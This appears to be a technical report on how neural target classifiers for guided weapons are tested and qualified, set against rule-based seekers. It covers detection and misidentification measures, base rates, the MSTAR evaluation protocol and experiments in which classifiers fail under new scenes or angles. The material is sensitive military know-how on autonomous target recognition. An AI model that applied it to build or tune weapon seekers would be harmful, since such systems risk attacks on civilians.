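# Qualifying neural target classifiers for weapons, compared with rule-based seekers

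## Seekers, neural classifiers and what it means to qualify them

A seeker is the part of a guided weapon that finds the target. It consists of a sensor, usually an infrared camera or a radar, and a computer that processes the sensor's data and steers the weapon. Some seekers only follow an object that a person has already picked out. Others search an area of ground or sea without help, which requires automatic target recognition (ATR), the detection and classification of targets by machine. When the machine's output goes to a person who decides whether to attack, engineers call this aided target recognition.

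Weapons that find their own targets have existed for decades. According to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, the Sensor Fuzed Weapon entered the US Air Force inventory in 1994, after development work that produced an infrared sensor with target discrimination software. For a long time engineers wrote the rules for recognising targets themselves, and armed forces qualified the weapon by testing the sensor and the rules against listed targets, backgrounds and thresholds. It is still unclear whether the same practice can qualify a neural network that learned to recognise targets from examples.

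### From radar echo to attack decision

Take an invented weapon, a small glide bomb with a radar, which must attack tanks and nothing else. Engineers wrote all of its decision rules. As the bomb descends, the radar turns echoes from the ground into an image made of cells, each with a brightness. The software then compares every cell with its surroundings:

(x − m) / s > K

Here x is the brightness of the cell, m is the average brightness of a ring of cells around it, s is the standard deviation of that ring (how much its cells vary), and K is a constant the engineers chose. If x is 42, m is 12 and s is 5, the result is 6. If K is 4, the cell passes, and the software cuts out the region around it for a closer look. A lower K would let through more tanks, but also more barns and boulders.

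Next the software measures features, which are numbers that summarise the object. Suppose it requires the object to be between 5 and 9 metres long, and the brightest 5% of its points to return at least 30% of the reflected power. The second test helps separate vehicles from bushes, because metal vehicles reflect strongly from a few corners while bushes scatter the signal more evenly. The object is 7 metres long and its brightest points return 45% of the power, so it passes both tests.

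Finally, the software compares the object with stored radar images of a tank, an armoured personnel carrier and a howitzer, and computes match scores of 0.78, 0.61 and 0.40. The tank has the highest score, which is above the engineers' minimum of 0.7, and "tank" is on the attack list, so the bomb steers towards the object. If the best score had been below 0.7, the bomb would have treated the object as clutter and kept searching.

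The example's structure comes from a real system. *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak, Owirka and Netishen, 1993) describes a recogniser from Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT, with the same brightness test, three texture features and template match with a cut-off of 0.7. *A Low Cost Gun Launched Seeker Concept Design for Naval Fire Support* (Maurer, Rogala and colleagues, 2001) describes a design for a comparable infrared seeker for a naval gun shell. In one demonstration, the software discarded every region smaller than 20 pixels, larger than 1,000 pixels or below a set heat level. This removed all the natural background and left the target, a radar antenna, along with some hot reflections from buildings. Further shape tests removed the reflections.

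When a rule-based seeker misses a tank, an engineer can replay the recording and find the step that ruled out the tank.

### The same decision from learned parameters

A neural classifier can take the same patch of radar image and return the same kind of answer. The patch enters as a list of numbers, one for each cell. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, for example one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces one score, z, for each class, and a standard formula called softmax converts the scores into shares that sum to one:

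p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Suppose the scores are 4.1 for "tank", 2.0 for "truck" and 0.5 for "background". The shares are then 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. If the engineers set the attack threshold at 0.8, the bomb attacks. The engineers still write that threshold by hand, but the weights that produce the 0.87 come from training. Developers start with random weights, then repeatedly run labelled images through the network, measure the error and adjust every weight slightly to reduce it.

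According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of such parameters, which generally have no straightforward interpretation. A network small enough to run on a bomb's processor would have fewer, but still far too many for anyone to read as rules.

Template matching and softmax classification also treat unfamiliar objects differently. The template match measures how closely an object resembles a stored tank, and it can reject every object. Softmax shares must sum to one over the classes that the developers listed. If no class covers a combine harvester, the classifier still divides the full share among "tank", "truck" and "background", and "tank" may get most of it. Developers can add a separate test that rejects unfamiliar objects, but the basic classifier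 does not contain one.

### Two ends of a range

"Rule-based" and "learned" are ends of a range, and many older recognisers fall between them. Novak and colleagues made their templates by averaging radar images of real vehicles, 72 templates for each vehicle, and also tuned their thresholds on data. Kreithen, Halversen and Owirka describe the middle stage of the same system in *Discriminating Targets from Clutter*. It used a quadratic discriminator, a statistical formula that measures how far an object's features lie from those of known targets, and they examined fifteen candidate features to find the best set. A neural network fits many more parameters to data, and an engineer can no longer say what each one stands for.

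The older systems could also perform worse on data unlike the data used to tune them, a weakness that people now tend to associate with neural networks. Novak and colleagues set their thresholds so that the system found all 177 uncamouflaged vehicles in their data. When they then ran it on 162 vehicles under radar camouflage, it found 70%. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on ATR, explains that a measured probability of detection (the share of real targets that a system reports) predicts future performance only to the extent that future data resemble the test data.

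The rule-based design did make it possible to see where the losses occurred. The brightness test passed 82% of the camouflaged vehicles, 75% remained after the texture features, and 70% remained after the template match. More than half of the loss therefore occurred at the brightness test, where an engineer who had read the rules would have expected camouflage to have an effect.

### Qualification, certification and assurance

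Qualification is the testing and analysis that a weapon's developer and customer use to show that it meets its requirements before troops receive it. For a recogniser, the requirements usually include a probability of detection and a limit on false alarms under stated operating conditions. Operating conditions are the states of the target, sensor and environment that might affect performance, such as damage to a vehicle, a different viewing angle or a tree line behind the vehicle. Testers may also include confusers, which are objects that resemble targets but are not targets.

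Certification is a formal finding by an authority that a system meets a stated standard. A weapon may need several certifications. The Department of Defense lists safety, cybersecurity and interoperability among the main ones, along with others specific to a platform or mission, such as airworthiness or approval under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

Assurance is justified confidence, based on all the evidence and not just tests, that a system will behave as required. A weapon can pass its qualification tests and still provide little assurance. The Lincoln Laboratory radar, for instance, gathered its imagery at a look-down angle of 22.5 degrees and a range of 7 kilometres. A high score on that imagery would satisfy a requirement written for that geometry, but it would be much weaker evidence of performance in a steep dive from 2 kilometres.

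### The usual test sequence

Testing normally moves from parts to the whole. In the laboratory, engineers measure the sensor on a bench and feed recorded or simulated data to the recognition software. In developmental testing, teams test components, then subsystems, then the complete weapon, looking for its limits while designers can still change it. In operational testing, the intended users operate the weapon under conditions as close to combat as the range allows, to establish whether it does its job. In a parallel safety review, engineers list the hazards, which for a seeker include attacking the wrong object, and an authority judges whether the design has reduced the risk enough.

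The sequence relies on results carrying over from one stage to the next. If engineers change one threshold in a rule-based seeker, the other rules stay the same, and testers can concentrate on what the change affects. Retraining a neural network can alter every weight, so someone has to decide how much of the earlier evidence still applies. The Department of Defense considers this judgement a particular burden of machine learning.

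The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the independent US authority on whether weapons work before they reach the field. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) summarises an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Staffing had recovered to 45 by that September. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, in part because some had completed testing or ended. The auditors warned of a higher risk that weapons reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but did not report a case of this. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported in August that the Pentagon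 had also ended its public reports on weapons testing, which leaves outsiders with less information.

The sequence may change. GAO has recommended that testers take part in acquisition strategies and that testing become iterative, with continuing user input and digital twins (computer models that track the real system). According to GAO, as of March 2026 the Pentagon planned to revise its testing policies by the end of the year.

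### Why a munition is a hard case

Much military target recognition runs on aircraft and ground stations, where conditions are less demanding than on a munition. *Autonomous Target Acquisition (ATA) Tech Showcase* (Gray, 2023), an Air Force Research Laboratory briefing, compares a typical munition with a typical fire-control platform, the aircraft or vehicle that finds targets and directs weapons at them.

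| | Munition | Fire-control platform |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Expendable | Reusable |
| Cost | Relatively low | Relatively high |
| Sensors | Cheap | High-end |
| Size, weight and power | Tightly limited | Much less limited |
| Processor | Limited | Much less limited |
| Time to recognise a target | Seconds to minutes | Minutes or more |

The naval shell shows how tight these limits can get. Maurer and colleagues wanted a seeker that cost less than $10,000 a round and could survive a launch at 15,000 times the force of gravity. Under low cloud it would have about two to six seconds to find the target, and they named processing time as perhaps the most significant constraint. The shell had no data link from the ground, so nobody could correct it after launch. If the seeker failed to find its intended target, it was designed to fall back on any man-made object it could find. That may be tolerable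 when a forward observer has already located an enemy position, but much less so when there is a farmhouse next to it.

All of this affects qualification. Every live firing uses up the round, so firings are few. A cheap sensor gives the classifier poorer data, and a small processor leaves little room for a second program to check the first. A person watching a screen might notice when an aircraft's recogniser mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, but nobody can catch that error in a shell's last four seconds of flight.

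The traditional arithmetic of weapon effectiveness is also an awkward fit. *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives a simple version used by munitions engineers:

P(kill) = P(hit) × P(detect) × R(missile) × R(weapon)

The two R terms stand for reliability. If each probability is 0.9 and each reliability is 0.95, the chance that one shot kills the target is about 0.73. The product does not account for attacks on things that are not targets. A programme could raise P(detect) by loosening a threshold and report a better weapon, while increasing the risk to a passing truck. The misidentification rate, which is the share of non-targets of a stated kind that the system declares to be valid targets, therefore needs its own requirement and test.

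### Where the Pentagon draws the line

In its February 2025 guidebook the Department of Defense sets hand-written AI apart from machine learning. It calls the hand-written kind "procedural AI", meaning programs in human-readable code that carry out methods a human can understand. For testers, the guidebook's text runs, "nothing is new or special about procedural AI"; it is "just software", and standard software testing applies. With machine learning, the department holds that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many components, and it gives five reasons:

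- **Unpredictable outputs.** Errors often follow no known statistical distribution and do not grow gradually towards the edge of the system's working range.
- **Sensitivity to small changes in input.** A slight difference in the image can produce a sharply different answer. Testers may be unable to reproduce a result, because they can never present exactly the same input twice.
- **Complexity and opacity.** A tester cannot inspect the model and see which rule failed.
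- **High dimensionality.** There are too many combinations to sample, and failures can lie scattered among conditions in which the system works well.
- **Dependence on training data.** Objects or settings that are too rare or too common in the training set can turn into errors in use.

Frequent changes of configuration make matters worse, since testers may be evaluating a version that developers have already replaced.

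The list rests on an argument about interpolation. Testers of an ordinary weapon measure its performance under a range of conditions and infer what happens in between. If a seeker works at 1 kilometre and at 3, they assume it works at 2. This inference holds when performance changes smoothly. When it changes suddenly, testers can usually use physics to anticipate where, as they can for aircraft near the speed of sound. For most machine learning, no theory predicts where the sudden changes will occur. The department therefore warns that the usual test designs tend to overstate how predictable these systems are and to miss their worst behaviour. It wants testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately and to search for failures between the planned test points.

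Some weaknesses of infrared seekers are predictable from physics. Maurer and colleagues put the average contrast between a T-72 tank and grass at only about 1 degree. At some times of day, the contrast between a target and its background can vanish, an effect called thermal crossover. Testers know about this effect and can schedule flights for those hours. A neural classifier using the same camera would also suffer from thermal crossover, and might have other weaknesses that no one thought to test for.

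The department draws its line in the right place, but too sharply. Rule-based seekers can also change behavior suddenly. The invented bomb attacks at a match score of 0.70 and flies on at 0.69. Its engineers know that threshold and can test on both sides of it. They know less about which real scenes will produce a 0.69, and reviewing the code won't show them. "Just software" describes the program well enough, but not the fields, weather and vehicles it has to handle. The guidebook also presents the department's distinction as the test community's current consensus. How badly a classifier behaves when conditions change has to be measured for each model.

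If testers cannot cover the conditions that a weapon will meet, its sponsors have to build the case for fielding it from several kinds of evidence. They can score the classifier on labelled imagery and test it under conditions that deliberately differ from its training. They can carry the seeker under an aircraft and fire live rounds, then use statistics to work out what reliability a given number of error-free trials can support. Simulation extends the range of scenes, and coverage metrics estimate how much of the model, or of its possible inputs, the tests have exercised. Civil aviation regulators also examine the development process. Trials with human operators show what a person adds to the decision, limits on area, time and target class reduce the harm a mistake can do, and the service records of earlier weapons show what went wrong with them. How much of this an authority will accept,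 and in what combination, depends on the American, British or NATO guidance it follows.

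## Scoring recognition against labelled imagery: detection and false-alarm requirements

A qualification case for a recogniser usually begins with recorded imagery. A test team points the sensor at vehicles of known type and position, analysts label the images, and evaluators compare the recogniser's reports with the labels. Evaluators need only these reports, so they can score hand-written rules, stored templates and a neural classifier in the same way.

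Suppose the customer for the invented glide bomb writes the following requirement. In open farmland, at look-down angles of 15 to 30 degrees, the seeker must detect at least 90% of the tanks on the attack list. It must declare no more than 2% of trucks and tractors to be tanks, and it must raise no more than one false alarm per square kilometre. Each limit applies to a simple fraction:

Pd = correct detections / real targets presented

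misidentification rate = non-targets of a stated kind declared to be targets / non-targets of that kind presented

false-alarm rate = false reports / area searched

The division is easy. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what to count.

### What counts as one trial

Evaluators need a rule for deciding when a reported detection matches a labelled target. *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives several, including one that requires the reported point to lie within a set distance of the labelled point and another that requires the reported region to overlap the labelled one. Evaluators may also excuse a miss if the target was out of range, mostly hidden or under camouflage netting. A score that excused misses under netting would not show the Lincoln Laboratory radar's 70% result on camouflaged vehicles.

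Evaluators normally count the same vehicle as a new target in every image. This produces large samples with little effort, but 200 images of one tank reveal little about how the next tank will look. In video, a single rock can set off 30 false alarms a second, and evaluators have to decide whether to count them as one error or thirty. They also have to decide whether detecting the civilian version of a military truck counts as a correct detection, a false alarm, or a "don't care" case that has no effect on the result. If the weapon attacks without human approval, it only makes sense to count it as a false alarm.

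The choice of denominator matters just as much, because it can produce very different figures for the same behaviour. Suppose the farmland holds 50 trucks and tractors per square kilometre and nothing else confuses the seeker. If the seeker misidentifies 2% of them, it raises one false alarm per square kilometre. Some evaluators instead divide false alarms by "opportunities", the number of target-sized tiles that would cover the images. With tiles of 50 square metres, there are 20,000 opportunities per square kilometre, so the same seeker has a false-alarm probability of 0.005%.

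Terms also vary. Higdon's Air Force thesis, *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation* (2001), uses "probability of a false alarm" for false declarations divided by the number of confusers, which this report calls the misidentification rate. For a fuller review of the measures, Higdon refers readers to document 86-001 of the Automatic Target Recognizer Working Group. Higdon also ties any false-alarm rate per unit of area to the density of confusers in that area, so a rate measured on an empty desert range is a poor guide to the rate in a suburb. Sensors that look towards the horizon may have no area to divide by, so engineers use square degrees of view instead.

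Very low false-alarm rates are hard to verify in practice. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, evaluators would have to label everything in an area nearly the size of Connecticut to verify a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre. Without those labels, they could not tell whether a reported vehicle outside the test site was a false alarm or a real military truck on the road.

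### The mix of objects in the scene

Neither Pd nor the misidentification rate gives the chance that a declared target is a real one. That chance also depends on how many targets and confusers are present. Take a scene with 10 tanks and 1,000 trucks and tractors, and a seeker with a Pd of 0.9 and a misidentification rate of 2%. On average it reports 9 tanks and 20 other vehicles. Only 9 of its 29 declarations, or 31%, are right. In general:

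share right = (Pd × T) / (Pd × T + q × C)

Here T is the number of targets, C is the number of confusers and q is the misidentification rate. Only the ratio of confusers to targets matters. With the same seeker, the results are:

| Confusers per target | Share of declarations that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 100 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 4% |

Raising Pd would barely help in the original scene. If the seeker found all 10 tanks, the share of objects classified as tanks that really were tanks would rise only from 31% to 33%. To reach 90%, the designers would have to cut the misidentification rate from 2% to 0.1%.

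This matters most for a munition, which may attack the first object it accepts. If it encounters the objects in random order, roughly seven in ten attacks would be against a truck or a tractor, even though the seeker met both percentage limits in its requirement.

Test sets seldom have such a mix. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, describes ten standard test "missions" that the Air Force Research Laboratory assembled from radar images. Targets make up between 30% and 60% of the images in each. Even the mission labelled "target-poor" has only about 2.3 non-targets for every target, and a seeker with the rates in the example would be right in 95% of its declarations there. Evaluators can carry Pd and the misidentification rate from the test to the field if the conditions match, but they have to recalculate the share of correct declarations for the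 mix they expect.

### Moving the threshold

Both rates change when engineers move the decision threshold. The table below uses invented figures for a classifier that gives each object a score between 0 and 1. The last column applies the rates to the scene with 10 tanks and 1,000 confusers.

| Threshold | Pd | Misidentification rate | Share of declarations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.2% | 79% |
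| 0.8 | 0.90 | 2% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 6% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 20% | 5% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the probability of detection (Pd) against the false-alarm probability for every possible threshold. Engineers developed the method in the 1950s to evaluate radars. A Pd means very little without the corresponding false-alarm probability, because a recogniser that declares a target at every pixel has a Pd of 100%.

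Developers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is 1 for a perfect recogniser and 0.5 for guessing. This is a poor way to choose a weapon because two curves with very different shapes can have the same area. If the curves cross, one recogniser is better at low false-alarm rates and the other at high ones. A munition that has to pass hundreds of civilian vehicles can only operate at low false-alarm rates.

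A neural classifier's score of 0.87 for "tank" does not necessarily mean that the object has an 87% chance of being a tank. Such scores are often calculated as if all classes were equally common, but trucks vastly outnumber tanks on most roads. Setting a threshold also does not guarantee particular detection and false-alarm rates, because the ROC curve, like any measured Pd, holds only for data that resemble the test set.

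### The MSTAR protocol

The best-known attempt to account for conditions in the score came from Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR), a 1990s programme run by DARPA and the Air Force's Wright Laboratory. Its teams collected radar images of military vehicles from all sides. The public part of the collection, which Wise and colleagues catalogued, holds 17,096 target images at a resolution of one foot. These cover ten vehicle types, including a bulldozer and a truck that can serve as confusers, plus a non-vehicle test object. The public part also includes 100 images of scenery, in which a simple detector picked out 1,160 target-like patches, including small buildings, trees and fence corners.

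MSTAR's evaluators distinguished standard operating conditions, which stay close to those of the training images, from extended ones. The extended conditions in the public images include:

- **Depression angle.** The radar looks down at 15, 17, 30 or 45 degrees.
- **Variant and configuration.** A T-72 tank may be a different version, or carry fuel barrels or reactive armour.
- **Articulation.** A crew has turned the turret, raised the gun or opened a hatch.

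The programme also aimed to recognise partly hidden vehicles, but Wise and colleagues do not list obscuration among the conditions for the public set.

The extended conditions suited the model-based recogniser that MSTAR was developing. It predicted how a vehicle should look in a supposed situation and compared the prediction with the image. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, argued that such a system could handle new situations without retraining, whereas a system that relies on measured examples can handle only the situations in its reference data. To test this claim, evaluators have to know how much each test image differs from the training images. Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1997), in *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts*, therefore proposed separate measures of accuracy, extensibility, robustness and utility, so that evaluators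 would state how the test data relate to the training data and to the modelled conditions.

MSTAR also withheld some data from the developers, a practice called sequestration, because a developer who can see the test images can adjust the recogniser until it passes. In *MSTAR evaluation methodology*, Ross and Mossing (1999) describe three years of regular independent evaluations and treat independence as critical to the method. The public release left out two American howitzers that the evaluators had used as confusers, as well as several of the armoured personnel carriers.

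In *Automatic Target Recognition Using HNeT*, a Canadian defence research report, English (2001) found that a contractor had tuned its classifier partly on the test images, which sequestering them would have prevented. It did no harm in this case, since the results hardly changed when English tuned the classifier on the training images instead, but evaluators cannot count on that. The public MSTAR images are now useless as a blind test because anyone can train on all of them, and Wise and colleagues already knew of 150 papers that had used them.

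### How an average hides the worst cell

MSTAR's standard experiment uses three vehicle types: the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BTR-70 personnel carrier and the T-72 tank. The classifier learns from images of one vehicle of each type, taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees. Evaluators then test it on images taken at 15 degrees, which show the same vehicles and others of the same types.

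Evaluators enter the results in a confusion matrix, with a row for each true class and a column for each assigned class. The matrix below gives the results of MSTAR's baseline classifier, as English adapted them to match the public data. The last column gives the share of each row that was classified correctly.

| Actual vehicle | Called BMP-2 | Called BTR-70 | Called T-72 | Rejected as "other" | Right |
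|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMP-2 no. c21 (in training) | 175 | 8 | 0 | 13 | 89% |
| BMP-2 no. 9563 | 161 | 18 | 0 | 16 | 83% |
| BMP-2 no. 9566 | 150 | 31 | 0 | 15 | 77% |
| BTR-70 no. c72 (in training) | 0 | 270 | 0 | 3 | 99% |
| T-72 no. 132 (in training) | 1 | 2 | 188 | 5 | 96% |
| T-72 no. 812 | 13 | 35 | 112 | 35 | 57% |
| T-72 no. s7 | 8 | 28 | 131 | 24 | 69% |

The headline score for this table is 89%, which excludes images that the classifier rejected as "other". Counting those rejections as failures lowers the score to 82%, and including only the four vehicles that were absent from training lowers it further, to 71%. The lowest score in the table is 57%, for T-72 no. 812. A commander would care most about the results for unfamiliar vehicles, since the enemy is unlikely to field the same vehicles that appear in the training images.

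English ran the same experiment with HNeT, a commercial classifier that learns its own features from examples and whose maker offered it as a replacement for neural networks. The headline score rose from 89% to 95%, and English concluded that HNeT was a strong candidate for an operational system. But the score for T-72 no. 812 rose only from 57% to 63%, and HNeT misclassified 30 of that tank's 195 images as a BMP-2. English also used each vehicle's recorded heading to rotate all the images to a common direction. A weapon would have to estimate the heading, and would sometimes get it wrong.

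In an easier test, with ten vehicle types that were all in the training set and no confusers, HNeT made 9 errors in 5,392 images, a score of 99.8%. The same classifier thus scored 99.8%, 95% or 63% on images from one collection, depending on which vehicles the evaluators included and how they grouped them. A requirement for "90% correct" that doesn't list the vehicles and conditions lets the contractor choose among such figures.

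The matrix also has no row for non-targets, so even a perfect result would not show how often the classifier mistakes farm trucks for targets. To test false alarms, English used six other vehicles from the public set because the two howitzers were unavailable. Some of them, such as the T-62 tank and the BTR-60 personnel carrier, closely resembled the targets, which should have made the test harder than the original. HNeT still performed better, but the two false-alarm curves cannot be compared exactly because they come from different confusers. A requirement for the misidentification rate therefore has to specify the kind of non-target.

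### Conditions in combination

Evaluators also have to choose which combinations of conditions to test. Higdon found that they commonly changed one factor at a time. For example, they would image a tank on grass with its turret forward, turn the turret and image it again, then put the turret back before changing anything else. As a result, they seldom, if ever, tested complex combinations. With ten factors that each have two settings, changing one factor at a time requires 11 test conditions, while testing every combination requires 1,024.

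Higdon recommended factorial designs, which vary several factors together, and fractions of them that keep the number of conditions manageable. The ATR Working Group had made a similar case in 1990, especially for tests in which each data point is expensive. Higdon's thesis demonstrated the approach with simulated results, so it supports the statistical argument but doesn't show how real recognisers behave when conditions combine.

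The public MSTAR images have the same gap. Wise and colleagues count only 743 images of articulated vehicles among the 17,096 target images, all taken at depression angles of 30 or 45 degrees. An evaluator therefore cannot use the set to measure how a turned turret affects recognition at 15 degrees. The evaluator could measure the effects of angle and turret separately and add them, but the sum is correct only if the two do not interact.

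### What carries over to a neural classifier

Detection and false-alarm measures apply unchanged to neural classifiers, because neither the definition of a false alarm nor the base-rate formula depends on the method of recognition. *Exploring Characteristics of Neural Network Architecture Computation for Enabling SAR ATR*, by Melzer, Severa and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, describes how convolutional networks, which learn visual features layer by layer, can replace the whole chain of hand-designed steps. The team still assessed its networks on MSTAR images and on a newer set that pairs simulated radar images with measured ones.

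The list of test conditions is harder to carry over to a neural classifier. Engineers who wrote a rule about length or brightness know which conditions affect it. They can predict, for example, that a side view will change a vehicle's apparent length, and include different views in the test plan. A neural classifier may rely on something that no one thought to list. Suppose every tank in the training images stood on the same field. The network may learn the texture of the field along with the shape of the tank, and the texture would then help it score well on new images from that field. Wise and colleagues guarded against a crude form of this by removing the giveaway information from the file headers and telling users not to let a recogniser exploit the recorded site or time. A network could still pick up the same clue from the pixels without anyone intending it.

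The argument by Keydel and colleagues about measured examples applies to neural classifiers as much as to the older template matchers. English went further in 2001, arguing that no theory could extend any recogniser's results to new conditions, so all evidence of success was anecdotal. On that view, armed forces could use target recognition to assist an analyst, who learns its limits by trial and error, but not in an autonomous system. English's argument fairly describes a network whose features nobody can name, but it is too strong for a rule whose effect an engineer can derive from geometry, such as a limit on length.

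Evaluators can reduce the gap by basing test conditions on how the training data were collected as well as on the physics of the target. They can withhold whole sites, seasons, individual vehicles and sensor units from training, then set a minimum score for every cell of the test matrix as well as for the average. Experiments are needed to measure how far neural classifiers' scores fall under such changes. Even a long list of test conditions cannot cover every object a weapon may meet. Yu (2022), in *Automatic Target Recognition from an Engineering Perspective*, describes the move from closed settings, with a fixed set of targets and known backgrounds, to open ones as a challenge for the whole field, and judges the field's test and evaluation methods still immature.

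## Experiments that move neural classifiers away from their training conditions

A high score on familiar imagery does not show how a classifier will perform over different ground or from a different angle. Researchers can measure the effect of such changes by scoring a trained network, changing one condition and scoring it again. The experiments below all used radar images. Infrared cameras are sensitive to other changes, such as ground temperature, so the figures do not apply to infrared seekers.

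### New scenes and new angles

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest recent results. The team, at China's National University of Defense Technology, collected drone radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone terrain and bare soil. They trained ten networks and tested them with one condition changed at a time. The table gives the percentage of images that the networks classified correctly. ConvNeXt is a network designed for photographs, and SARATR-X is one first trained on about 180,000 radar images.

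| Change between training and test | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | Range across all ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (images divided at random) | 96.0 | 96.4 | 76.4–96.4 |
| Open ground to city, factory and woodland | 16.5 | 19.5 | 12.9–33.6 |
| Look-down angle of 15° to 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1 | 39.9 | 21.8–43.1 |
| One 60° sector around the vehicle to the other 300° | 21.1 | 26.4 | 14.9–29.0 |
| One radar band to another | 88.4 | 89.2 | 60.9–89.2 |
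| One polarisation to others | 83.1 | 84.6 | 49.0–84.6 |

The two networks each lost about 7 points when the radar band changed and more than 75 when the scene changed. HDANet scored highest on new scenes, at 33.6%, although it had scored only 89.1% in familiar conditions. A buyer who chose the network with the highest score in familiar conditions would have picked SARATR-X, which scored 19.5% on new scenes.

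A shortage of training images cannot account for this fall. The networks in the scene test had 19,584 training images, against 68,091 in the unchanged test. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reports that ConvNeXt, trained on the smaller set, scored 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8% on the new scenes. Scores on familiar scenes are probably inflated, however, because a random split can put nearly identical views of a vehicle in both training and test sets. The task is also harder than a munition's, because the network has to tell 40 vehicles apart, including 13 cars, and confusing two cars would not matter to a seeker's user.

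MSTAR's extended conditions are an easier test. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes the usual angle experiments, in which a network trains at 17° and then has to recognise three vehicle types at angles up to 45°, or four types at 30°. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time with three types, compared with 2.5% with 40. Liu and colleagues report that many methods have already reached peak performance on the popular MSTAR tests of angle and vehicle version. That success is weak evidence of robustness, because the same kinds of network performed worse on the newer images.

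Shaya also varied the look-down angle while holding the number of training images fixed. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. This decline is fairly gradual, which is better for testers than the Department of Defense's warning about sudden failures would suggest. But accuracy differed even between gaps of the same size. A network trained at 30° scored 71% at 45°, while one trained at 45° scored only 42% at 60°.

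In the same experiment, networks trained at 15° and 60° scored 73% on held-out images at those angles, but about 57% at 30° and 45°. A test team that flew only the two outer angles would have overestimated performance at the angles between them.

Adding training images of some vehicles from a new angle can make a network worse at recognising other vehicles from that angle. Developers will usually have images of some vehicles from every angle and of others from only a few. Shaya imitated this by training a network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60°, and of another ten at 15° only. At 60°, the network classified the 30 types correctly 69% of the time and the other ten 9% of the time. When no vehicle had training images at 60°, accuracy on those ten was higher, at 22%. In the mixed case, the network assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the 30 types, apparently because it had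 learned to associate the steep view with those vehicles.

If the same effect occurred in a seeker, gaps in its training data on civilian vehicles could lead it to mistake them for targets. Suppose a developer has images of every tank on the attack list from steep angles, but images of farm trucks only from shallow angles. The network would tend to label a truck as a tank during a steep dive, while still scoring well on the tanks. Shaya calls such errors confident, but the published figures count labels and omit the network's scores, so they do not show whether a higher attack threshold would have stopped the errors.

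### Vehicle or background

A fall in accuracy on new scenes suggests that networks use the ground around a vehicle as well as the vehicle itself. To test this, Shaya trained separate networks on whole images, on images with a square around the vehicle blacked out, and on the square alone. The figures are again percentages of correct classifications.

| Input | MSTAR, usual test | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
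|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1 | 90.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle square only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 30.8 |
| Guessing | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the MSTAR case, the network was given only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, with the vehicle missing, yet it identified the vehicle type correctly nearly three-quarters of the time. Evidently, either each type stood on ground with a distinctive texture or the radar recorded each type in slightly different conditions. The collection details that might explain this are not public.

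The background-only score shows that the ground contains enough information to identify the vehicle, but not that a network trained on whole images uses it. The new scenes provide better evidence of that, because the network scored 8 points higher on them without the background. The background may have lowered the score by more than this, because the "vehicle" input was a square 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's bounding box was 45, so roughly two-thirds of the input was still ground and shadow.

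Specialists have long known about this effect in MSTAR. Shaya credits Schumacher and colleagues with showing in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting clutter shared between the training and test images. Belloni and colleagues later tested a network trained on whole images. Blacking out the clutter reduced its accuracy from 98% to 33%, nearly as much as blacking out the target, which reduced it to 27%. When Geng and colleagues kept the vehicles but replaced the ground behind them, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. Li and colleagues (2023) called the problem "noncausality", meaning that the network relies on features that do not determine what the target is.

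Belloni's 33% and Shaya's 98.5% were both measured without the background, but only Shaya's network was also trained without it, so the results don't conflict. A network can learn to recognise the vehicle alone, but it may not do so if the ground is an easier clue.

In *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories instead used nine methods to compute attribution maps for six networks. These maps mark the pixels that most influenced a network's output. The maps for VGG16, a large network, concentrated on the vehicle more than on its shadow, while those for the much smaller MNASNet showed no clear preference. All nine maps of one cargo truck had a bright spot at the tip of the vehicle, so fitting a different bumper might affect how the truck is classified.

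Attribution maps alone are poor evidence for a qualification case. Bauer and colleagues cite work showing that some popular methods produce much the same map whatever the network's parameters are, so those maps cannot be describing the network. Their own measure of how faithfully a map reflected the network also changed with the attribution method. Only two of the six networks seemed to have faithful maps with one method, while all six did with another. A map can suggest tests, such as swapping the ground or hiding the front of the truck, and the scores from those tests provide the evidence.

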